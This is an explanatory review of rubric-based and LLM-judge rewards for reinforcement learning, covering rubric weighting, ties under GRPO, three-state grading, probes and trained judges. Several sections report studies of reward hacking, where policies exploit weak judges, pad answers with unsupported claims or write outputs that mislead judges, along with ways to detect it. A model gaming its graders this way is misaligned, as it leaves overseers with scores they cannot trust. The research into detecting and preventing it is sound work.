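The design draws heavily on *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). For each prompt in that paper, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each one essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9). Pitfalls are phrased positively, so an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake.

In this invented example, a user asks how to treat a burn from boiling water.

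| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water (essential) | 1.0 | Met | 1.0 |
| Says when to see a doctor (essential) | 1.0 | Met | 1.0 |
| Says to take off rings near the burn (important) | 0.7 | Unmet | 0 |
| Suggests covering the burn with cling film (optional) | 0.3 | Met | 0.3 |
| Avoids recommending butter or ice (pitfall) | 0.9 | Met | 0.9 |
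| Total | 3.9 | | 3.2 |

The reward is 3.2/3.9, or 0.82. Each verdict is 0 or 1, so five verdicts can combine in 32 ways, which here give 20 different rewards. Adding up verdicts also reduces the effect of the judge's random errors. If a judge gets each of ten equally weighted criteria wrong 10% of the time, independently, the resulting error in the reward has a standard deviation of about 0.09. With a single verdict and the same error rate, the reward would be 0 instead of 1, or 1 instead of 0, 10% of the time.

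A sum also lets an answer make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. An answer that mentions the rings but recommends butter gets 3.0/3.9, or 0.77, only slightly less than the safe answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that policies learn to exploit this by meeting easy criteria instead of a critical one, and tests groups of criteria that must all hold. If the two essential criteria and the pitfall formed one such group, worth 2.9 points, the answer recommending butter would get 1.0/3.9, or 0.26. But a good answer would lose all 2.9 points if a single verdict within the group were wrong.

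### Rubrics against a single overall score

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, they trained another policy on the judge's overall 1-to-10 rating of each answer, without a rubric. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written grading criteria, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

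In the best method, however, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10, instead of separate verdicts to be added up. Adding up separate verdicts with fixed weights also improved on the untrained model, but the researchers say fixed weights can be brittle. Their results are therefore better evidence for spelling out the criteria than for judging each one pass or fail.

A second experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, shows where the gain came from. The policy trained on plain ratings scored 23.9%. The score rose by about eight points when the judge saw a reference answer (31.7%) or used a rubric that a model had written without one (32.0%). It rose by twelve points, to 35.9%, when the rubrics were based on reference answers. Rubrics written by people gave a similar score of 34.8%.

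GPT-4o-mini also graded the trained policies' answers in the main HealthBench comparison, so part of the 31% gain may come from learning to score well with that particular judge. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, which has known answers, is more trustworthy but much smaller.

Rubrics can also do worse than a single score. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) trained an image model to show a person wearing a chosen garment. Many images can be right, so there was no reference to base a rubric on. For garments photographed flat, the images averaged 6.02 errors, weighted by severity, before training, 5.60 after training on rubrics and 5.37 after training on one overall score. For garments photographed on another person, the figures were 5.49, 5.53 and 5.28, so training on rubrics didn't help. The best reward came from a judge that counted errors silently and gave a graded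 score for each aspect of the image. The main metric also counts errors, which may favour that method, but this doesn't explain why rubrics did worse than a single score.

### Ties within a group

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same reward, which often happens when each answer gets a single right-or-wrong verdict.

Ties are much rarer with rubrics. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy on medical questions with an average of 11.5 criteria each, also using groups of eight answers. In the first pass through the data, 2.80% of groups tied exactly. By the third pass, 7.73% did, and 85.2% of those ties were between answers with full marks. A rubric therefore delays ties, but they become more common as the policy learns to meet every criterion. The rewards also included a length penalty and a third grade, in addition to pass and fail, for wrong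 content. Both separate some answers that would otherwise tie.

Even when the answers in a group don't all tie, most of the verdicts on them may contribute nothing to the training signal. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found that between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria, depending on the dataset and policy, received the same verdict for every answer in a group. Such a criterion adds the same amount to every answer's reward, and that amount cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

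GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also cancel the weights. If seven of eight answers meet every criterion and the eighth misses one, the eighth gets an adjusted reward of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, whether the missed criterion is essential or optional. Weights matter only when the answers in a group differ in more than one way.

The judge's token probabilities can break ties without changing the questions. In *Rubric-ARROW*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) replace each true-or-false verdict with the probability of "true" minus the probability of "false". They tested this on pairs of answers from two instruction-following benchmarks. On InfoBench, verdicts alone tied 140 of 488 pairs, and using the probabilities ranked 98 of those correctly. Counting a tie as half right, overall accuracy rose from 78.3% to 83.6%. On IFBench, using the probabilities ranked 68 of 115 tied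 pairs correctly, but ranking them at random got 67 right, and overall accuracy rose only from 70.4% to 70.9%.

### What a pass mark can't show

Ties are a visible loss of information. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) studies a loss that doesn't show even in the full record of verdicts. The paper treats each verdict as the result of the judge comparing a hidden score with a cutoff. An answer can get much better or worse without changing the verdict, as long as its score doesn't cross the cutoff.

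One such change is a stretch, which multiplies every score's distance from the cutoff by the same positive factor. Suppose the scores on one criterion follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cutoff is 0. About 69% of answers pass. Stretching the scores by a factor of 1.5 raises the mean to 0.75 and the standard deviation to 1.5, and still 69% pass. The passing answers have become better and the failing ones worse, but no verdict has changed.

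A third grade makes this change visible. With a second cutoff at −1, answers between the two cutoffs are graded "partially met" and answers below both are graded "not met". The stretch then raises the "not met" share from 7% to 12% and lowers the "partially met" share from 24% to 19%.

Cole proves a general version for scores that jointly follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). With pass-or-fail verdicts, two sets of scores produce the same distribution of verdicts, including how often the criteria agree with one another, exactly when stretching each criterion's scores around its cutoff, by a factor that can differ between criteria, turns one set into the other. For any criterion with three or more grades and fixed cutoffs, the only possible factor is 1, which means no stretch. Having more than three grades rules out no further stretches under this model, although it can make other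 changes detectable.

To test this on realistic scores, Cole had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 judge grade a policy's answers to mathematics problems from MATH and science problems from SciBench on seven criteria, then fitted the Gaussian model to the grades. Stretching one criterion at a time gave 14 cases. None of the stretches could be detected from pass-or-fail verdicts, as the theorem guarantees, but all could be detected with three grades. At a stretch of 1.5 and with 1,024 answers, a statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate detected the change at least 96.5% of the time on MATH and 97.7% on SciBench.

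Those detection rates are a best case, because the test used the exact distributions of grades before and after the stretch. A real monitor would have to estimate at least one of them. The cutoffs must also stay fixed, but Cole found that they drifted during training by more than sampling noise would explain.

The paper models ordinary improvement as one shared quality that raises all the criteria together. This model fitted MATH and SciBench only approximately, and on HealthBench it predicted the changes during training less well than assuming no change. Cole suggests that medical tasks are too varied for a single shared quality.

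The constructed stretches also have no known natural counterpart. Cole searched four pools of candidate answers for a harmful change that was exactly invisible, and found none. The closest attempt raised the reward by 3.07 points and lowered accuracy by 4.40 points, less than the five-point drop the search required, and it also failed to meet the standard for invisibility.

More grades can't distinguish a change from real improvement if both affect the grades in the same way. Cole constructed two policies whose implied accuracy differed by 18.25 points but whose grades on all seven criteria had the same joint distribution. A flattering or polished style might cause the same problem if it raised the grades on every criterion in the same proportions as real competence does. Distinguishing style from competence would then require outside evidence, such as known answers.

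Cole recommends grading each criterion as fully met, partially met or not met, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The paper proves that pass-or-fail verdicts lose information, but it doesn't compare policies trained with two grades and with three, so it doesn't show how much the lost information matters for training.

A partial grade also differs from the judge's confidence that an answer meets a criterion. Suppose a criterion requires three drug names and an answer gives two. The judge can be 99% sure that the answer fails, so a perfectly calibrated probability of "met" would be 0.01, hardly more than for an answer that names no drugs. A partial grade would give credit for the two names.

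### Correct, missing or wrong

Zhu and colleagues trained policies with two grades and with three. In the two-grade version, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge decides whether each criterion is met, and the reward is the share of criteria met. In the three-grade version, which has no partial pass, correct content scores +1, missing content 0 and wrong content −1, and the reward is the average score.

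Suppose a rubric has 12 criteria. One answer covers eight correctly and omits four, while another covers nine correctly and gets three wrong. Binary scoring gives them 0.67 and 0.75, so it ranks the answer with the errors higher. Three-state scoring, which deducts a point for each error, gives them 0.67 and 0.50.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy averaged 49.26 on six medical benchmarks after binary training and 51.51 after three-state training. Training rewards were higher with binary training (0.780 to 0.802) than with three-state training (0.751 to 0.753). The researchers take this as a sign of reward hacking, in which longer answers get credit for more criteria while adding unsupported claims.

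The training rewards are weak evidence of that, because the two versions use different scales. The binary reward runs from 0 to 1 and the three-state reward from −1 to 1. If the judge marks the same criteria "met" in one version and "correct" in the other, the three-state reward for any answer is the binary reward minus the share of criteria the answer got wrong, so it will usually be lower even for identical answers.

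The gain of 2.25 points also does not show that more grades are better in themselves. The third state penalises false statements, which the binary reward treated like omissions, so the two policies were trained towards different goals as well as with different amounts of information. Half of the average gain came from one benchmark, PubMedQA, where the score was 64.8 with the binary reward and 71.6 with the three-state reward. The untrained model scored 76.4 there, so both rewards lowered the score, the three-state reward by less.

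The researchers used one training seed for each policy, and another of their results suggests that scores may vary widely between runs. When all eight rewards in a group tied, they had a judge compare pairs of answers in both orders and used only the preferences that stayed the same. This gave a training signal to 90 of 847 tied groups, roughly 0.6% of all the groups in training. The medical average rose by 0.25 points, but the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 44.36 to 74.68. So few groups seem unlikely to explain a 30-point rise, and ordinary variation between training runs may be responsible. If runs vary that much, a difference of 2.25 points in the medical average could also be due to chance.

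### Weighing criteria by difficulty

Developers can also get more from binary verdicts by changing how they add them up. Yazdani and colleagues treat a rubric as an exam. In item response theory, a statistical method for analysing tests, each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Here the candidate is an answer of quality z, and the probability that it meets a criterion is

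P(met) = Φ(a(z − b)),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of z that best explains an answer's whole pattern of verdicts, combined with a prior assumption that most answers are near average.

For example, a rubric might have three equally weighted criteria, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and a discrimination of 1. Three answers that each miss a different criterion all score 0.67 if the score is the share of criteria met. With a standard normal prior, the estimated quality is 0.34 for the answer that misses the hardest criterion, 0.37 for the one that misses the middle criterion, and 0.25 for the one that misses the easiest. The last answer ranks lowest because it misses a criterion that nearly every answer meets.

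Across four datasets and three policies, this method left between 2% and 58% fewer tied pairs than adding up points. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 policy, the share of criteria met after training was 1.7 percentage points higher on average than with ordinary weighted sums, but it was 0.2 points lower with a smaller Qwen model and only 0.1 points higher with an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Each condition had only one training run, so these results don't show that the method produces better policies in general.

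Estimating each criterion's difficulty reduces the amount of judging, because the judge can skip criteria that would be less informative about the current answers. With half the criteria judged, the 4-billion-parameter policy scored within 0.1 points of one trained by ordinary GRPO on the full rubric. On the medical and science datasets, judging time roughly halved and each training step took 23.5% to 28.7% less time.

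The method assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, an assumption similar to the one that failed for Cole on HealthBench. A rubric whose criteria for brevity and completeness conflict would violate this assumption. But the assumption can be useful without holding exactly. With the network's estimates frozen during training, the gain on the medical dataset was 2.4 points, the largest of the four.

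### Probes in place of written verdicts

The verdicts may be the weak point of rubric-based rewards, especially when the judge is a small model. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of getting a verdict on a single criterion from the same model: its written yes or no, the probabilities of those two tokens, and a probe of its activations. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference.

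On science answers, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge scored 0.443 with written verdicts, 0.449 with token probabilities and 0.835 with a probe on its activations. The score is the F1 averaged over met and unmet criteria, so a judge can't score well by marking every criterion as met. The activations therefore contained far more information about whether the criteria were met than the written verdicts or token probabilities did.

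The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using the probe's probability for each criterion in the weighted sum. The policy's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643 under GPT-4o's grading. Training instead on the written verdicts of an 8-billion-parameter judge raised the score to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time. The evaluation had only 100 prompts, and the 95% intervals overlap (0.573 to 0.708 for the probe and 0.523 to 0.662 for the judge), so the evidence that the probe saves time is stronger than the evidence that it improves quality.

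The comparison also favours the probe, because GPT-4o both supplied its training labels and graded the final policies. Those labels covered just 500 answers and cost about $2.43. The researchers use "calibrated" to mean that they fitted the probe to GPT-4o's verdicts, and they don't report whether its 80% predictions were right 80% of the time. The result can't show how much using probabilities helped, because the probe also differs from the written verdicts in its training and model size.

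A more accurate probe didn't always train a better policy. An 8-billion-parameter probe scored 0.864 at matching GPT-4o's verdicts, better than the 1.7-billion-parameter probe, but the policy it trained reached only 0.506. In a small sample of groups from late in training, the larger probe's rewards were nearly the same for every answer, mostly close to 1. Such small differences can make learning very slow, as Razin and colleagues proved, and using probabilities as rewards doesn't prevent them.

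### Reward hacking with rubrics

A policy trained on a rubric learns to write answers that the judge applying the rubric will pass. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked how well such answers actually met the rubrics. They trained policies on medical and science questions with either a weak judge or a strong one, and had three leading models from different companies regrade the answers with the same rubrics. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used.

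With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly earned credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, both scores rose together, and the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% across both subjects, with no upward trend.

Both judges wrongly credited answers that met only part of a criterion, implied the required content without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the precise claim. Partly met criteria accounted for 36% of the wrong credits. A "partially met" option might reduce these errors, but Mahmoud and colleagues tested only binary verdicts.

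A stronger judge couldn't make up for gaps in the rubric. Even after training with the strong judge, judges that read the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of particular content, so adding claims could raise the score even when some were false. Better calibration wouldn't solve this, because a judge can assess every criterion correctly, with well-calibrated confidence, without checking whether the rest of the answer is true. Three-state scoring partly addresses this problem by penalising errors about the listed criteria.

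Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely those answers became when the rubric was hidden. This gap shrank while the policy was really improving and stopped shrinking when the panel's scores levelled off, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

Other researchers try to prevent the problem or study it under controlled conditions. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks hacking by having a stronger judge regrade the policy's answers every 20 steps. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), *Rubric Dropout* tries to prevent hacking by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* instead repairs defects in the rubrics before training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward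 Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to see when a policy starts to exploit each one, and test whether an automated agent can detect this from the training logs.

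## Judges trained on right-or-wrong verdicts

When the correct option is known, a program can check the judge's verdict against it. Developers can therefore train the judge by reinforcement learning, much as they train a model on mathematics problems with known answers. A written critique is much harder to train on directly because there is no correct answer to compare it with.

The judge receives a prompt and two answers that people have already compared. It writes some reasoning and finishes with A or B. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, call this the dominant way to train judges and write the reward as

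R = 1[c = c*],

where c is the judge's verdict, c* is the known label, and 1[ ] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it isn't. GRPO samples several judgements of the same pair and makes the text of the successful ones more likely, including all the reasoning before the verdict.

### Lucky verdicts

A judge that guesses between two options is right half the time, and a lucky verdict earns the same reward as a well-reasoned one. Suppose a judge reasons soundly on 60% of pairs, always reaching the right verdict, and guesses on the rest. It is right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its rewards go to guesses. Those guesses also have a lot of influence on training with GRPO. Bay and Yearick proved that GRPO's updates are largest when half the group succeeds, which is the typical result when a judge is guessing.

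Much of this noise cancels over many pairs. But a bad reason that usually leads to the right verdict, such as praising the longer answer, keeps earning rewards, so training does little to discourage it until the judge finds one that works more often.

Hong and colleagues divide judging into choosing the criteria and applying them. For a mathematics problem, the criterion is obvious, so rewarding the right verdict mostly trains the judge to check more carefully. When comparing chat answers, a judge can carefully apply the wrong criterion and pick the wrong answer. The reward is zero whether the judge chose the wrong criterion or misapplied the right one, and every token in the judgement is penalized equally.

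### Learning from the reasons people gave

People who compare answers often write down why they preferred one. The training data in this study, a cleaned version of HelpSteer3-Preference, includes a reason of one or two sentences for each pair, which the verdict reward does not use. Hong and colleagues use it through self-distillation, in which the same model acts as both student and teacher. The student judges the pair without the reason. The teacher has the reason in its prompt and computes its own probabilities for every next token of the student's judgement. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each position, so the judge gets guidance when it names a criterion.

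For example, one annotator wrote that the better explanation of some code "correctly includes" a point. In the part of the judgement that lists criteria, the student did not strongly favour any criterion, while the teacher gave "Correctness" a probability of 97%. In a story-writing comparison where the annotator had stressed factually verifiable details, the student gave "Originality" 83%, while the teacher spread its probability over several alternatives, including "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

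The researchers think these two kinds of guidance differ in value. Where the reason makes the teacher surer than the student, they suspect that the judge mostly memorises one word for a criterion. Where it makes the teacher less sure, the judge learns to keep several relevant criteria open. They measure the difference with entropy, which is higher when a probability distribution is more spread out:

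entropy shift = entropy of the student − entropy of the teacher.

Their method ranks the positions in each judgement by this shift and trains only on the lowest 30%. The table compares judges trained from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 are sets of answers with known preferences. Chat is part of RM-Bench, and factuality and mathematics are parts of RewardBench 2.

| Training | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 | Chat | Factuality | Mathematics |
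|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 85.8% | 74.8% | 74.1% | 71.8% | 87.4% |
| Self-distillation, all positions | 85.5% | 74.8% | 76.7% | 78.5% | 81.4% |
| Self-distillation, selected positions | 87.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% | 79.2% | 84.2% |

The human reasons helped most where it is hard to choose a criterion. On RewardBench 2, the plain verdict reward still did better on mathematics and on safety, scoring 92.4% to 88.4% on the safety questions.

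Self-distillation on its own didn't raise the overall averages, so the improvement depends on selecting positions. Discarding 30% or 50% of positions gave an average of about 80.7% over the two benchmarks, hardly more than the 80.2% from keeping everything. Only discarding 70% gave a clear gain, to 82.5%. Discarding a random 70% gave 79.6%, so training on fewer tokens doesn't explain the gain. I still want to see the 70% setting tested on new benchmarks, since the researchers compare the settings on the same two.

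Another remedy is to grade the reasoning itself. In *EnGRICH* (2026), a model is given the task and both answers, without access to the human label, and lists one to five points that a sound comparison should address. A separate verifier reads the judge's critique, with the final choice removed, and records how the critique deals with each point. Removing the choice prevents the verifier from approving weak reasoning because it led to the right verdict. However, the training signal now depends on two more models, either of which can be wrong.

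### How accurate trained judges are

Hong and colleagues ran several released judges on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, leaving out its section on ties. RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained with right-or-wrong rewards, scored 69.6%. Nvidia's 49-billion-parameter Nemotron judge scored 72.4%, and Hong and colleagues' own 30-billion-parameter judge scored 77.2%. All three specialised judges scored below Claude Sonnet 4, a strong general model from 2025 that was only prompted, which scored 81.5%.

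These overall scores are averages over five subjects of very different sizes. The precise instruction-following subject has just 160 items but counts for a fifth of the total. The self-distilled judge scored 48.8% on it and the judge trained on verdicts scored 42.5%, each with a standard error of about four points. This subject accounts for roughly half of the 2.4-point difference between the two judges' overall scores.

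*Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports more recent figures, but it used somewhat different test procedures, so its scores shouldn't be ranked with the earlier ones. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3.8-27B scored 84.7% when the researchers read its verdicts from token probabilities. Skywork-Reward-V2, a conventional 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs, scored 89.4%. On JudgeBench, the Skywork model scored 74.4%, Qwen3.8-27B 70.8%, and a judge built on Qwen3.8-27B to output probabilities over named options 78.0%. Judges of this size still have difficulty with the subtle errors of fact and logic that JudgeBench focuses on.

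Some published accuracies are probably too high because training and test data overlap. Hong and colleagues found that about 918 of the 1,553 validation pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference were exact copies of training pairs. They removed the copies, but a judge validated on the original split could score well by memorizing training pairs.

To test whether better judging led to better answers, the researchers had GLM-4.5-Air write eight responses to each creative-writing prompt, and each judge picked one in a knockout tournament. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the picks with reference responses. Picks by the judge trained on verdicts won 55.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the judge trained on selected positions. The researchers did not train a policy on these choices because, they explain, doing so with each judge would have required several full reinforcement learning runs.

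### Judges tested by the policies they train

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did run such experiments in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold-standard judge, whose verdicts they treated as correct, was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They used its labels to train smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The small judges then supplied the rewards for three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the gold-standard judge rated the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. The small judges were meant to reproduce the gold-standard judge's preferences, so a policy that scores well with its own judge but poorly with the gold-standard judge has exploited a fault in the small judge.

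In the main runs the judges gave scores from 0 to 9 instead of picking a winner. The researchers trained non-reasoning judges to output the gold-standard judge's score immediately. Reasoning judges learned to imitate its written reasoning as well as its score, and then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (predicted score − gold score)²/81,

or −1 for a malformed reply. Being off by one point costs 0.01 and being off by three costs 0.11, so this is a graded version of the right-or-wrong reward. Most of the benefit of this last stage was tidier output. The share of malformed replies fell from 5–10% to under 1%.

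Each policy was trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, with the small judge's probability-weighted average score as the reward. Policies trained with either kind of judge eventually received scores close to the maximum of 9 from that judge.

With non-reasoning judges, the gold-standard judge's ratings rose for a while and then fell, and by the end every policy showed severe reward hacking. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but neither they nor a penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented the fall. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard ratings kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. Some of that rise came from outputs that mislead judges, including judges not used in training.

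A high gold-standard rating therefore shows that the policy learned what the gold-standard judge rewards, which isn't always a good answer. I suspect imitation explains both halves of the result. A small judge that copies the gold-standard judge's reasoning also copies its errors, so a policy that exploits the small judge's faults tends to score well with the gold-standard judge too. A non-reasoning judge makes more mistakes of its own, which the gold-standard judge can detect.

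### Similar test scores, different policies

The researchers also measured each small judge in the usual way, by its agreement with the gold-standard judge on 738 fixed examples. On their scale, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Small judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Policies, as rated by the gold-standard judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Severe reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
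| 4B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | High ratings |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | High ratings |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement of the six, so anyone choosing from the middle column would pick it, but it still produced reward hacking. The gold-standard judge had written the rubrics for each prompt. Rubrics carry a risk of reward hacking in other settings too. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than a point on the test, but one led to highly rated policies and the other to reward hacking.

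The last two rows are the most relevant to training judges by their verdicts. These judges reasoned before scoring, but they learned only from whether the score was close to the right one. They reached good agreement on the fixed test, but their scores did not hold up as a reward in training. For that, the judges also needed to see the gold-standard judge's reasoning, which fits Hong and colleagues' complaint that a reward for the outcome gives too little information about how to judge.

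Longer reasoning also helped. The researchers trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens on average before scoring. These judges had agreement of 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively. Policies trained with the 43-token judge were the first to earn high rewards from their own judge, and they showed more reward hacking than policies trained with the 200-token judge. On average, policies trained with the 982-token judge did better than both.

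High accuracy on a fixed test can't guarantee a sound reward, because training changes the kind of answers the policy writes. The 738 test examples came from a pool of existing language models, before any policy had been trained to score well with a judge. If a judge badly overrates one answer in a thousand, a test of that size has a 48% chance of containing no such answer. A policy that writes 1,024 answers a step for 1,200 steps would produce about 1,200 of them even if it never changed. Reinforcement learning then makes each kind of overrated answer more common once the policy has produced it.

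The experiment doesn't show how much calibration matters. Liu and colleagues varied whether and how long the judges reasoned, and what they imitated, but they didn't compare judges that differed only in how well their probabilities matched reality. They also relied on a single gold-standard model. Human ratings of the same policies would have shown how much the high scores reflected real quality.

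What a judge sees can also affect the policy more than the judge's test accuracy suggests. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that only read a website's code with judges that also saw a recording of an AI agent clicking through the site. On 6,858 pairs of websites with human votes, the recordings raised accuracy from 65.6% to 69.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 68.2% to 70.2% for a trained reward model, but GPT-5.6 Luna showed no significant gain. In reinforcement learning, a policy trained with a reward model that saw only the recordings made websites of comparable quality to one trained with a reward model that saw only the code. However, the share of websites that failed to build was 7.2 percentage points lower with the recordings, and the policy wrote less unnecessary code.

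### The cost of comparing every pair

Liu and colleagues repeated their main experiment with one policy and 8-billion-parameter judges that picked the better of two answers. They trained the reasoning judge with a right-or-wrong reward. On the fixed test, the non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold-standard judge on 90.0% of pairs and the reasoning judge on 94.8%. Despite this high agreement, the non-reasoning judge led to severe reward hacking, as it had in the experiment with scores. The reasoning judge's policy again earned high ratings, partly by misleading the judge that gave them.

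The researchers set each answer's reward to the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. With eight answers, the reward can be 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, so the verdicts produce a graded reward without using the judge's probabilities. The average reward in a group is always one half, however much the policy has improved, so the researchers tracked progress by comparing the policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

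The drawback of pairwise judging is the compute it requires. Scoring eight answers takes eight queries, but comparing every pair takes 28. For 16 answers, the totals are 16 and 120. On the same hardware, training with the pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with scores, which the researchers gave as their reason for not running larger experiments. Their longest runs with scores took around 120 hours, with as many GPUs serving the reasoning judge as training the policy, so runs six times as long would take about a month.

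Controlling for position bias doubles the number of comparisons. *Focal Reward* (2026) queries its judge about every pair in both orders and averages the results, or 56 queries for eight answers. Each query also covers a full rubric, with true-or-false verdicts for hard rules and scores from 0 to 10 for softer qualities. Both judges that Yu tested were more accurate when comparing answers than when scoring them, so the extra queries can be useful, but a developer could instead use the same compute for longer reasoning or a larger judge.

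A knockout tournament is a compromise that takes less compute. Eight answers need seven comparisons, fewer than the queries needed to score them. The result is less reliable, because the best answer has to win three times in a row. If the judge is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the best answer wins 73% of the time. At 80% accuracy, it wins 51% of the time. The tournament also gives little information about the order of the losers, because four of them are eliminated after one comparison.

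### The judges behind Kimi and DeepSeek

Several leading open-weight models have trained with judges of this kind. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, judges its own answers to open-ended prompts by comparing them in pairs against a set of rubrics. Some of the rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking, such as a rule against opening with praise for the user's question. Moonshot also keeps training the judge while the policy trains, using tasks whose answers can be checked. This is meant to improve the judge's verdicts on tasks where nobody can check them, and to help it keep up with the policy's changing answers.

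Its successor, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model described in *Kimi K3* (2026), went through reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the K3 judge is an agent that writes a rubric, then ranks the candidate answers in a tournament of binary comparisons. Binary comparisons force the judge to pick a winner every time, but ties can be common. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 43 ties on 196 easy factual questions when DeepSeek compared two ways of searching the web.

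DeepSeek has also moved towards models that judge their own answers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions. A single judgement was right 87.0% of the time on RewardBench. Taking the majority of six judgements raised this to 89.6%, with the largest gain on reasoning questions. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, DeepSeek dropped reward models that output a single number for DeepSeek-V4, and the policy itself now serves as the judge, following a rubric.

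When the judge and the policy are the same model, training changes both. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tracked the verdicts of a coding agent that compared pairs of its own attempts that had both passed the tests. Every ten steps, the researchers checked 200 of these verdicts against those of Kimi K2.5. Agreement, measured by F1, stayed around 0.6 to 0.7 but fell somewhat at later checkpoints, while the agent kept improving on its tasks. Kimi K2.5 can also be wrong, so the decline could reflect either worse verdicts or a growing difference between the two models' preferences.

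*Calibrated Decision Rewards* states that none of the reports on Kimi K2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 gives the calibration of its judge's scores. Kimi K2's developers list a finer treatment of calibrated uncertainty as future work, but for the policy's answers rather than the judge's scores. Their rubrics penalise disclaimers and hedging, and they warn that the model may therefore sound more certain than it should. A judge with perfectly calibrated confidence in its verdicts could still teach the policy to sound too certain if the rubric favours the more assertive answer.

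## A calibrated judge tested against an uncalibrated one

A developer could test whether calibration matters for training by training the same policy with two judges that differ mainly in how well their probabilities match reality. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* comes closest to this test. Rudransh Agnihotri and Manasvi Kapoor of the company FuturixAI trained one small model four times, changing only the reward. They were testing their own company's judge.

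### From a question to a reward

The judge is a 26-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3.8-27B, with an added output layer that gives a probability for each named option. It answers what the researchers call a typed question, which comes with its own options. Here the question is "Is the assistant's final answer to this math problem correct?" and the options are "correct" and "incorrect". The judge receives the problem and the policy's answer but not the reference answer. It writes no reasoning, so each question takes one forward pass, a single run through the network.

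The researchers ask the question with the options in both orders and average the two probabilities of "correct". They then correct this average p with a two-parameter formula known as Platt scaling:

reward = σ(a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b).

The values a and b were fitted to 1,024 labelled answers that four other models gave to MATH problems, and stayed fixed during training. For this judge, a is 1.04 and b is −0.56, so an average of 0.88 becomes a reward of 0.82.

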